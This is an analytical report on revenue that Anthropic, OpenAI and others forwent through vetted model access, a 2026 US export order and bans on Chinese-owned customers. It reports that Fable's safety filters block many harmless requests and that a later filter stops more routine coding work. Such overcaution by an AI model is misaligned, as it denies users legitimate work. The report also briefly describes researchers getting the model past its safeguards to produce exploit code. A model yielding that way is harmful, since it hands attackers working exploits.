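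Anthropic continued the split in November, releasing Fable 5.2 for everyone and Mythos 5.2 for vetted security teams and life scientists, who apply through separate verification programmes. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber features on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic sells without vetting, so approval now sometimes unlocks a feature of a model the customer already has.

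### OpenAI's Astra and Google's Argon

OpenAI planned from the start to give GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). On 1 September 2026 it named Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety rules. It began offering the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and said in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it over the following days.

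Everyone else gets a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access to those capabilities through a programme called Daybreak. A law firm or software company that doesn't need them therefore lost at most a few days of access to Astra. OpenAI lost what that customer would have spent on Astra in those days, minus what the customer spent on older models instead.

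Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Customers without access could still buy older models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, released four weeks earlier. To estimate Google's loss, an outsider would need to know how long the restriction lasted and how many customers would have paid more for Argon in that time.

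### The customer stays and buys something else

When a ban on a Chinese-controlled company works, Anthropic loses everything that company would have spent. A company that can't get Mythos Preview can still buy Opus 4.8. Anthropic then loses only the difference between what the company would have spent with Mythos Preview and what it spends without it, unless the company leaves for a rival because of the restriction.

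The table shows the price of the same job on each model. It assumes a customer whose software reads a billion tokens and writes 100 million, roughly what a busy team of programmers might use.

| Model | Who could buy it | Price per million tokens, input / output | Bill for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Glasswing members | $25 / $125 | $37,500 |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | $10 / $50 | $15,000 |
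| Fable 5 | General customers | $10 / $50 | $15,000 |
| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | $8 / $40 | $12,000 |
| Opus 4.8 | General customers | $5 / $25 | $7,500 |

Output costs five times as much as input on every model, so the price ratio between any two models is the same for any mix of input and output. A customer who would have done the job on Mythos Preview but used Opus 4.8 instead paid Anthropic $30,000 less. If the customer had only $7,500 to spend, however, it would have given Mythos Preview a fifth of the work, and Anthropic would have received the same amount either way.

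Any estimate for the nine weeks from 7 April to 9 June depends heavily on whether customers' budgets were fixed. Anthropic booked an average of about $127 million a day in the second quarter, or roughly $8 billion over those 63 days. Suppose customers would have moved 1% of that spending, $80 million, to Mythos Preview. If their budgets were fixed, Anthropic gave up nothing. If they would have run the same work at five times the price, it gave up $320 million, more than the top of the range its executive expected the ban on Chinese-controlled companies to cost.

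The higher figure is unrealistic, because few customers would pay five times as much for routine work, and because Anthropic might never have charged the public the Glasswing rate. At Fable 5's price, twice that of Opus 4.8, the same 1% would have brought in an extra $80 million. The estimate leaves out new customers a better model would have attracted.

Some of this revenue may have been delayed rather than lost. A bank that wants to check its old code for security flaws once can do so in June instead of April, and Anthropic gets paid either way. But a programmer who uses Claude all day will not go back in June and redo April's work on the better model. Everyday work like this probably makes up more of Anthropic's sales than one-off jobs, so most of the extra money customers would have spent during a delay is lost.

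Since June, there has been little difference between what vetted customers and other customers can buy. Mythos 5.2, which only vetted customers can buy, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. A customer who doesn't work on security or biology has little reason to want Mythos.

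The safeguards also reduce revenue, though. If Anthropic charges Opus 4.8's price whenever Fable 5 hands a request over to it, Anthropic earns half as much from that request. Fewer than 5% of sessions are affected, so if they are of average size, this would reduce Fable's revenue by at most 2.5%. Anthropic would lose more if annoyed customers left. It acknowledges that it set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests, and that many users have complained about them.

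### Was Mythos Preview held back for safety or for lack of chips?

Anthropic said it limited access to Mythos Preview for safety reasons and that the model had already found thousands of *zero-day* vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. Its hacking ability came from general training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. This made the restriction expensive, because Anthropic could not sell the model's improved coding ability without also selling its improved hacking ability until it had safeguards that could separate the two.

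Anthropic's later behaviour fits this explanation. In the month before releasing Fable 5, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It then sold the model publicly. It had also chosen Glasswing's members largely for the software they maintain, whereas a company that merely lacked chips could have sold its limited supply to the highest bidders.

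Mythos 5 provides the best evidence that safety mattered. It shares a model and a price with Fable 5, so the same request should use about as much computing on either. Anthropic would therefore save no chips by restricting Mythos 5 while selling Fable 5 to everyone. The restriction can only be about what the model will do, which makes the same explanation more believable for the preview two months earlier.

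The evidence for a capacity limit is circumstantial. Anthropic says demand has always exceeded its computing supply. It charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.8, which suggests that the preview was costly to run, although Anthropic may have set the price high for other reasons. The price then fell by 60% in nine weeks, as one would expect if Anthropic had found a cheaper way to serve this class of model.

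Anthropic also rationed Fable 5 after deciding that it was safe to sell. When the model returned in July after the shutdown described below, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after 7 July they had to buy extra credits to use it. A shortage of chips may explain these limits, though Anthropic might also have wanted heavy users to pay more.

The two explanations are compatible. Safety concerns probably determined who got Mythos Preview in April, but a shortage of chips could have limited sales if Anthropic had opened it to everyone. The revenue forgone would then depend on how much each model earns per hour of computing. If Mythos Preview needed five times as many chips per token as Opus 4.8 and sold for five times the price, Anthropic earned as much by using those chips for Opus, and its loss over the nine weeks was close to zero even if customers badly wanted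 the stronger model. Anthropic has not disclosed how much computing either model needs.

### The export order of June 2026

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after it released them. The main dates come from Anthropic's announcements and the Commerce Department's letters.

| Date, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
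| 12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington | Anthropic receives the order and then disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The government clears Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platforms |

The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the department's letter cited national security authorities but did not explain the specific concern. Paganini's *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter.

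The order could apply to users inside the United States because US rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export, known as a *deemed export*. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June withdrew the licence requirement for both deemed and ordinary exports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

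The government acted after researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested several of its older models and some of its competitors' models, and said all of them could produce the same demonstration. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026).

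Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so Fable 5 returned as a slightly worse product.

Anthropic chose to limit Mythos Preview but had no choice about the order, so the sales lost to the order are a cost of regulation and don't show how much Anthropic was willing to give up. Part of the loss came from Anthropic's lack of nationality checks. American customers account for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales. If they would have bought Fable 5 in the same proportion, more than half of the lost sales may have come from customers the order did not cover, except for any foreign staff they employed.

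The interruption also lasted longer for some customers than for others. Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 in the cloud channel, which is almost half of its business, "as quickly as possible" after 1 July, but gave no date. A few American users of Mythos 5 regained access after two weeks, when the Commerce Department approved "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

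### What Anthropic told investors about the order

Anthropic described the June order in its prospectus, but Reuters' account of the filing contains no figure for lost sales. Anthropic did warn investors about lost revenue, but over different government actions. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It discussed the June order separately, saying that it had disabled the models, that the government had later lifted the restrictions, and that something similar could happen again.

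Even the February warning is not an estimate. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so a material loss would have to come mostly from private customers put off by the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic warned that these customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

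A sudden shutdown gives customers a similar reason to hesitate. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that other developers might now hold back new models for fear of losing "billions in revenue" to such an order. He was describing what could happen to a company like OpenAI, and did not explain how he arrived at the figure. Roytburg also reported that foreign customers might move to domestic models, and noted that China has its own while Europe has no real equivalent. There appears to be no public estimate of what Anthropic lost in June.

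### Why quarterly revenue can't show the loss

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days at the end of the second quarter. Anthropic's annual run rate was above $47 billion shortly before the order, or about $129 million a day, so its total sales over 18 days would have been around $2.3 billion. Only sales of the two disabled models were at risk, and customers could use Opus 4.8 instead.

If customers would have spent 10% of that $2.3 billion on Fable 5 but did the same work on Opus 4.8 at half the price, Anthropic lost $116 million, about 1% of the quarter's $11.56 billion. If Fable 5 would have taken 30%, the loss was about $350 million, or 3%. Both shares are guesses, and 30% seems high for a model that had been on sale for three days, since most businesses test a new model before they build it into their software.

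To detect a loss of 1% to 3% in the quarterly total, we would need to know to within about a percentage point what the total would have been otherwise. Anthropic's own forecasts were much less accurate. Before the order, it told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now*. Actual revenue was $660 million higher, despite the shutdown. Anthropic had also forecast a run rate above $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. By the middle of August, the reported figure was above $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

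Revenue beat the forecasts, but it might have been higher still without the shutdown. The forecasts were too low by more than any plausible loss. Revenue also rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to $11.56 billion in the second, an average of about 1% a day, so losing 5% of sales for 18 days is like running five days behind that growth path for the period.

A comparison with the third quarter, when revenue reached $16.96 billion, is no more useful. Fable 5 came back on the first day of that quarter, so any sales lost to the shutdown in June lowered second-quarter revenue and should have made third-quarter growth look stronger. Growth instead slowed sharply. Lost June sales therefore can't explain the slowdown, although the shutdown could have contributed if customers lost confidence in Claude and spent less from July onwards.

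That indirect effect could be larger than the 18 days of lost sales, but outsiders can't separate it from the effects of price changes, stronger competition and unpopular models, which probably also slowed growth that quarter. Growth then picked up. Anthropic's adjusted run rate reached about $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. If the order drove some foreign companies away, new business more than made up for the lost revenue.

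Anthropic could make a better estimate from its own records. It knows which customers tried Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, and could compare their total spending over the next few weeks with that of similar customers who had not. Even this would be rough, because customers who try a new model in its first three days are unusually keen, and some were only testing it.

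## Was the revenue given up for safety, or for other reasons?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have turned away Chinese customers to keep their models from foreign armies and spies, to stop rivals from copying them, or to reduce their legal risk. They may also have wanted to please the US government or look responsible to the public. A developer that benefited from refusing these customers sacrificed less than the revenue it gave up.

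### OpenAI in June 2024

OpenAI said what it would do but not why, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that it was unclear what had prompted the move. Any account of OpenAI's motives therefore has to rely on circumstantial evidence.

Commentators quickly pointed to US regulation. On Friday 21 June 2024 the US Treasury published a draft rule on American investment in Chinese AI, and OpenAI sent its warning the following Monday. But the draft covered investors, not companies selling access to a model. CSIS's *Anatomy of a Technology Blockade* (2024) explains that the rule was meant to close a gap in existing controls, which stopped American companies from selling sensitive technology to China but did not cover American investors.

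The Treasury accepted comments on the draft rule until 4 August, almost four weeks after OpenAI's block took effect, according to Akin Gump's *Treasury Issues Proposed Regulations Prohibiting Certain US Investment in Chinese Technology Companies* (2024), so OpenAI was not complying with a rule already in force. President Biden had ordered the rule in August 2023, so the draft was expected, and OpenAI probably did not design its block over a weekend in response to it.

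Other proposals were more directly related to OpenAI's business. Lu lists a Commerce Department plan from January 2024 to make cloud companies verify foreign users, a Reuters report in May that the department wanted export controls on closed models, and a bill in Congress that would let the government control exports of AI models. OpenAI may have wanted to act before such rules took effect. GZERO Media called its decision "likely prophylactic" and noted that no government had forced it.

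Microsoft faced the same proposals and kept selling OpenAI's models in China, so legal risk can't be the whole explanation. Lu quotes the writer Kevin Xu as saying that Microsoft's cloud team had sales quotas to meet in every region, while OpenAI, a start-up without quotas, could more easily leave a market for other reasons.

OpenAI did have evidence of misuse. In February 2024 it closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, which had used its services for tasks such as building malware and writing phishing messages. Shortly before the block, it appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board's safety and security committee. But OpenAI identified these groups without blocking whole countries, and the block mainly affected users who didn't hide their location, since a state hacking group can rent a foreign server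 at least as easily as a start-up can.

OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent distillation. Lu expected the block to hurt Chinese developers who trained their models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI has since complained about this practice, but it didn't give it as a reason for the block in 2024.

OpenAI also has not said why it tolerated API traffic from China for about a year, why it stopped doing so in July 2024, or whether it objected to Chinese companies buying the same models from Microsoft. Without a stated reason, there is little basis for counting any of the revenue lost to the block as given up for safety.

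### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic explained its ownership rule in a September 2025 announcement, which gives three ways Chinese-controlled companies might misuse Claude. The company has more self-interest in preventing some of these than others.

| What Anthropic feared | Who would be harmed | What Anthropic gains by preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that end up serving Chinese military and intelligence services | The United States, its allies and people under surveillance | Little directly |
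| Distillation to advance Chinese AI | The same people, and Anthropic | Protection for the model it sells |
| Competition with "trusted technology companies" from the US and allied countries | Those companies, including Anthropic | Weaker rivals for itself and its customers |

According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive emphasised the military and intelligence reason to the Financial Times. Semafor also cited a Wall Street Journal report that a wide range of Chinese companies were helping the army adopt AI, for uses from designing underwater drones to making combat decisions. If many ordinary companies do this work, a ban limited to arms makers would miss most of them.

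Competition is a separate concern from safety. If a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary uses Claude to write accounting software and takes customers from an American firm, the American firm loses sales, but nobody is in danger. Preventing this protects American industry, which includes Anthropic.

Anthropic would answer that security and commercial competition are connected. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the United States should not help Chinese AI platforms spread by supplying them with its best models. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) compared this with 5G telephone networks, where he said other countries had filled gaps in China's technology until its companies were strong enough to crowd out their American and allied competitors. On this view, the country whose AI the world adopts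 gains political influence, so commercial competition is a security matter. This argument may hold for cloud platforms and AI models, but it is hard to apply to accounting software.

Amodei has denied a protectionist motive, though in a different dispute. In July 2026 some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to protect its closed-model business. Anthropic had become the best-known company not to sign an industry letter defending such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He wrote that banning American businesses from using these models would protect US AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

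That denial is credible for open-weight models, because he was rejecting a policy that would have helped his company. It is harder to apply to the ownership rule, because Anthropic had listed competition with US and allied firms among its reasons for the rule.

### Why self-protection weakens the claim

Refusing revenue is good evidence of a principle only if a company without that principle would have taken the money. A bakery that refuses to sell its sourdough starter to the bakery across the street loses a sale but keeps its customers. A greedy baker would do the same, so the refusal is not evidence of the baker's values.

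Similarly, an AI developer that turns away $10 million from a rival likely to train a competing model on its outputs may lose less than that, or even come out ahead. If it expects that model to take $8 million of its sales, its expected net loss is $2 million, even though it can truthfully say that it refused $10 million.

Some of the customers Anthropic excluded, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, make competing models. But the ownership rule adds little protection against distillation, which Anthropic's terms already banned, and it also excludes Chinese-owned manufacturers and banks that have no competing model. Refusing those manufacturers and banks gave Anthropic little commercial protection, so the revenue lost from them is better evidence of sacrifice.

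Anthropic also expected some of the excluded customers to buy from its rivals, according to Hughes (2025), *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups*. A Chinese group that moves from Claude to OpenAI's models on Azure can still compete with American companies, so a company thinking only of its own market position would have had little reason to give up the revenue. Such switching also makes the ban less useful for security.

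### Law, government and reputation

Anthropic cites legal risk as one reason for not selling in some regions, but no law required it to exclude companies by ownership. "No one told us to do that", Amodei said in the Bloomberg interview quoted by TweakTown. Anthropic may have expected stricter rules later, but in 2025 legal risk was a weak reason for the ban.

Anthropic had more to gain from good relations with Washington. In July 2025, two months before the ban, it won a two-year, $200 million agreement with what is now the Department of War. In October, after the White House's AI and crypto czar had criticised its views on regulation (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025), Anthropic defended itself in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Amodei listed the areas where the company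 agreed with the Trump administration and said that the ban had meant "forgoing significant short-term revenue". Chhabra cited the ban to the Senate in December, and Amodei raised it again in February during the dispute with the Department of War.

Anthropic therefore used the ban in Washington three times in just over four months. This shows that the ban was useful there, but not that Anthropic adopted it for that purpose. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, so they could not make up for the revenue lost to the ban. In both the October statement and the Senate testimony, Anthropic also argued against selling advanced chips to China, a position with powerful opponents in the chip industry. It could hardly have asked chipmakers to give up Chinese customers while keeping its own.

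The ban did not protect Anthropic from the government, if Anthropic hoped it would. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the White House then restricted its strongest models in June 2026. An unnamed source in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) said this was partly because the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion also shows that being seen selling to Chinese groups could have been dangerous for Anthropic.

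Amodei told Bloomberg, "The message we're trying to send is that we're different", and added that Anthropic had to earn that reputation through its actions. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has argued that Anthropic's safety claims and commercial interests reinforce each other, because a reputation for managing risk reassures investors before a share offering. The centre was writing about Amodei's policy essays, but its argument also applies to the ban.

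*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses Anthropic of using American policy to weaken its competitors. A more generous column on the Chinese news site Guancha argues that Anthropic's attitudes to China and to the Pentagon both follow from a worldview the company has long held, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*.

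The record mostly supports the Guancha column. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Amodei was calling for technology sanctions on China before the ban, particularly after DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek was both a competitor and a security worry, so the timing doesn't show whether competition or security concerned him more.

### Do bans help Chinese developers?

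Critics say that refusing customers advertises Chinese models and sends their makers money. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, predicts that most foreigners who lose access to the best American models will switch to "good enough" Chinese ones at a fraction of the price. His South China Morning Post column is mainly about the US export order of June 2026, which Anthropic did not choose. But he also mentions that Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase cut off their Hong Kong staff from Claude in April and June, based on a strict reading of Anthropic's terms. So Anthropic's regional block was costing it business from American banks.

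Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, criticized the order more sharply. In Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, he called the combination of the order and continued chip sales to China "a gift to China". Anthropic also opposes the chip sales, so Khan's position is closer to Anthropic's than the phrase suggests.

On the first trading day after the order, shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, rose 32.8% in Hong Kong. Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026) reported that the company had also just released its strongest model, GLM-5.2, so investors may have been reacting to either the order or the release.

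The usage figures have the same problem. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that users of OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between hundreds of models, sent 25 trillion tokens through Chinese models in the last week of June. That was more than double the figure at the end of May and 78% more than they sent through American models. But Chinese models had already overtaken American ones several times since February, and price was a large part of the reason. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that moving to cheaper Chinese models, along with other steps, had cut its AI spending nearly in half.

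Token counts also overstate Chinese developers' revenue. KrASIA estimates that GLM and Kimi, another Chinese model, cost about a twentieth as much as Anthropic's latest models. If every Chinese model on OpenRouter had been that cheap and every American model had been sold at Anthropic's prices, Chinese developers would have earned about an eleventh as much as American ones that week, despite handling more tokens.

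None of this shows where the customers excluded in 2025 went. The order gave every foreign customer reason to wonder whether American models would stay available. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said that companies and governments would reconsider relying on a particular model. Anthropic's ownership rule gave a German company with no Chinese owners much less reason to worry.

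There is little good evidence on the 2025 ban. Notebookcheck reported that Zhipu offered Claude customers a migration kit with about 20 million free tokens, and that Alibaba promoted its own model to them. A month after the ban, KrASIA's *Anthropic's China ban seen as low impact* (2025) reported that analysts expected little effect on AI development in mainland China because users were still reaching Claude through relay sites.

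By December, Zhipu's developer tools were bringing in just over $14 million a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zhipu Grows Revenue and Users on Path to China's First AI IPO* (2025). Anthropic's executive had expected the company to lose at least seven times as much. But Zhipu's revenue understates how much work moved. If GLM cost a fifth as much as Claude, the ratio Politis gives for two 2026 models, $14 million of GLM could replace about $70 million of Claude. Some of Zhipu's customers would have come anyway, since its coding business had started growing quickly with GLM-4.5, released before the ban.

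Zhipu probably gained millions of dollars from the ban, which would matter to a company of its size. Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers may have gained too, but figures for them are missing.

Supporters of the ban reply that Chinese developers lack chips more than they lack customers. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important factor that could let China catch up. In January 2026 Zhipu had so little spare computing capacity that it cut daily new subscriptions to its coding assistant to 20% of the usual number, according to The Edge Singapore's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars*. A developer that short of capacity can't serve many more customers, even if Anthropic's ban leads them to switch to it.

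Amodei adds that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, bringing them within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, a Chinese AI developer gains more from access to Claude's outputs than from the customers Anthropic turns away. This is a stronger argument for banning Alibaba than for banning a Chinese-owned car maker, which is more likely to buy Chinese AI than to build its own model.

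Revenue and a rising share price also help a company buy chips, so the critics' argument could strengthen over several years. For 2025, though, the known sums are small and the chip shortage was real. The critics have a better case against the June 2026 order, which unsettled customers worldwide.

### How much of the cost was for safety?

One rule caused Anthropic's whole loss, and each motive supported that rule, so dividing the loss by motive (for example, 60% for security and 40% for reputation) would be misleading. We can instead ask whether Anthropic would have adopted the rule for security alone, and subtract from the loss whatever it gained in other ways.

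Anthropic probably would have imposed the ban even without the commercial benefits. The ban fits views that Amodei had expressed for years, excludes many companies that pose no competitive threat, and gave business to Anthropic's American rivals. Most of the $100 million to $300 million that the executive expected to lose can therefore count as the cost of a national-security policy. The commercial benefits should be subtracted from that amount, especially the benefit of cutting off customers that build competing models, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much those customers were spending.

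Whether a national-security policy is also a safety practice depends on what safety means. In his July 2026 post, Amodei says his main concern is that authoritarian governments will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will be seriously misaligned, pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

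The ownership rule mostly addresses the main concern. If that concern counts as safety, most of Anthropic's net loss was the cost of a safety practice. If only the secondary concern counts, very little of it was, because the rule turns away a Chinese-owned furniture maker but accepts a criminal with an American company. Vetted access to Mythos fits this narrower meaning much better, because it limits dangerous cyber capabilities whatever the customer's nationality.

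## Did rivals match these restrictions?

Anthropic's ownership rule is the only one of the four restrictions that no rival has publicly adopted. OpenAI also blocks customers by location and checks identities, and both OpenAI and Google have limited some of their strongest capabilities to approved customers. Microsoft, which sells other developers' models as well as its own, has matched almost none of the restrictions. The table gives the date of each restriction and the policy or statement behind it.

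| Developer | Regional block | Ownership rule | Identity verification | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes: list of supported API countries, enforced against China from 9 July 2024 | No: statement to the Financial Times, July 2026 | Yes: Verified Organization, April 2025; current help page, October 2026 | Yes: cyber features of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Yes: Supported Regions Policy, latest version 12 November 2026 | Yes: announced 4 September 2025, now part of the same policy | For some accounts: help page, by June 2026; privacy policy, 8 July 2026 | Yes: Project Glasswing, 7 April 2026 |
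| Google | Partly: sells in Hong Kong and Singapore; statement, July 2026 | No: confirmed sales to Chinese groups' Singapore units, July 2026 | None reported | Yes: Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026 |
| Microsoft | Not for companies in China: statement, July 2024; closed to individuals on the mainland from 21 October 2024 | No: Bloomberg reported large sales to ByteDance, June 2026 | None reported | None reported |
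| Meta | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| xAI | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

"None reported" means that neither the press nor the developer has drawn attention to such a restriction, though the developer's terms could still contain one. The comparison is therefore mostly between four companies and provides little information about Meta and xAI.

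### Regional blocks and open weights

US sanctions explain part of the overlap between the developers' country lists, because they bar American companies from most sales to Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Anthropic's policy also excludes Crimea and the Ukrainian regions of Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, Al-Manar reports.

China is different because developers mostly decide for themselves whether to sell there. US law allowed Microsoft to sell OpenAI's models to companies in China, for example. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude both the mainland and Hong Kong, Google sells in Hong Kong, and Microsoft sells to companies in both. When OpenAI began enforcing its block in July 2024, Microsoft, its closest commercial partner, said publicly that it would carry on as before, and so was well placed to take the customers OpenAI cut off.

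A developer can't enforce a regional block on an open-weight model, because anyone who has the model's files can run it on their own computers. Meta has released many of its models this way. A licence can forbid use in a particular country, but the developer has no accounts to close or traffic to filter, and users there can get the files from someone who downloaded them legally. The developer also gives up little revenue by excluding these users, since it wasn't charging for the files. It could still block access to a paid API that it runs on its own servers.

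A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track.

### Is Anthropic alone in restricting Chinese-controlled companies?

In early July 2026, Anthropic claimed to be the only frontier developer that restricts sales to companies controlled from China, including subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, as Free Press Journal reported. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore-based affiliates of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units*. Anthropic's rule would exclude these affiliates.

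The parent groups are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies that the United States accuses of links to the Chinese military, but the list does not prohibit these sales. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, calls Singapore a "side door" and says the sales rattled Washington because they were legal.

OpenAI rejected the principle behind an ownership rule. It told the Financial Times that nationality alone should not decide access, and that it lets some companies with Chinese owners or headquarters use its products in places where it can apply safeguards and watch for distillation. It also said it would rather the world used AI shaped by democratic values than AI controlled by authoritarian governments (*OpenAI dan Google Jual Model AI ke Afiliasi Raksasa Teknologi Tiongkok*, 2026).

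OpenAI refuses some Chinese-controlled customers. It cut off API users linked to Alibaba after suspecting them of distillation, and reported them to the US government, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). OpenAI's statement that it allows "some" Chinese-owned companies also implies that it turns others away. Anthropic's claim is wrong if "restricts" covers refusals like these, but if it means a general rule based on ownership, the claim fits everything known about OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

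Google relies on usage policies that forbid distillation, and it admitted that technically capable users can easily get around location-based limits. Anthropic cited this weakness as its reason for adopting an ownership rule, but Google has announced no such rule.

Microsoft has moved in the opposite direction. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that ByteDance was already spending heavily on Microsoft's services, largely to use OpenAI's models. According to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026), US lawmakers asked Microsoft in November for a briefing on reported talks about a further deal, which could let ByteDance use OpenAI's models through Azure. Nobody has reported a comparable rule at Meta or xAI, so Anthropic's claim is neither refuted nor confirmed for those two companies.

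When Anthropic announced its rule, the lawyer Nicholas Cook told AFP that it would lead people to ask whether others should do the same, TRT World reported. By late November 2026, almost 15 months later, none of the five other developers in the table had announced a similar rule.

### Identity checks and vetted access

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona to check identities, but OpenAI requires verification for certain models and features, while Anthropic mainly checks accounts it already has doubts about.

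OpenAI's business check also collects much of the information OpenAI would need to enforce an ownership rule. OpenAI may compare a company's documents with registration or tax records and carry out "compliance or risk screening". It can reject an organisation for not meeting its current eligibility requirements, which its help page does not define, and it won't give further details about its decisions. The page includes no ownership test, but if OpenAI added one without announcing it, a rejected company might never find out why.

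Vetted access spread faster than the other restrictions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all adopted it between April and September 2026. Before it restricted Astra, OpenAI had also limited public access to an earlier model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the Trump administration, according to a 3 August letter from five Democratic senators described in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

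Government pressure helps explain at least one of these restrictions. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Ten days later, the export order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The senators complained that the government's process was a "black box" and that developers might be "overcorrecting" in response.

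Anthropic announced Glasswing eight weeks before the executive order, so it can't be a response to the order. Anthropic and OpenAI both said that their models had become dangerously good at hacking, so each had its own reason to limit access. Google's reason for restricting Argon is less clear.

### Copying or a common cause?

If one developer copied another, it might say so, reuse the other's wording, or act soon afterwards with no outside event to explain the timing. No developer appears to have named a rival's restriction as the reason for its own. Companies that have mentioned each other's policies have done so to set themselves apart. Microsoft said in 2024 that OpenAI made its own decisions, and Anthropic said in 2026 that it stood alone.

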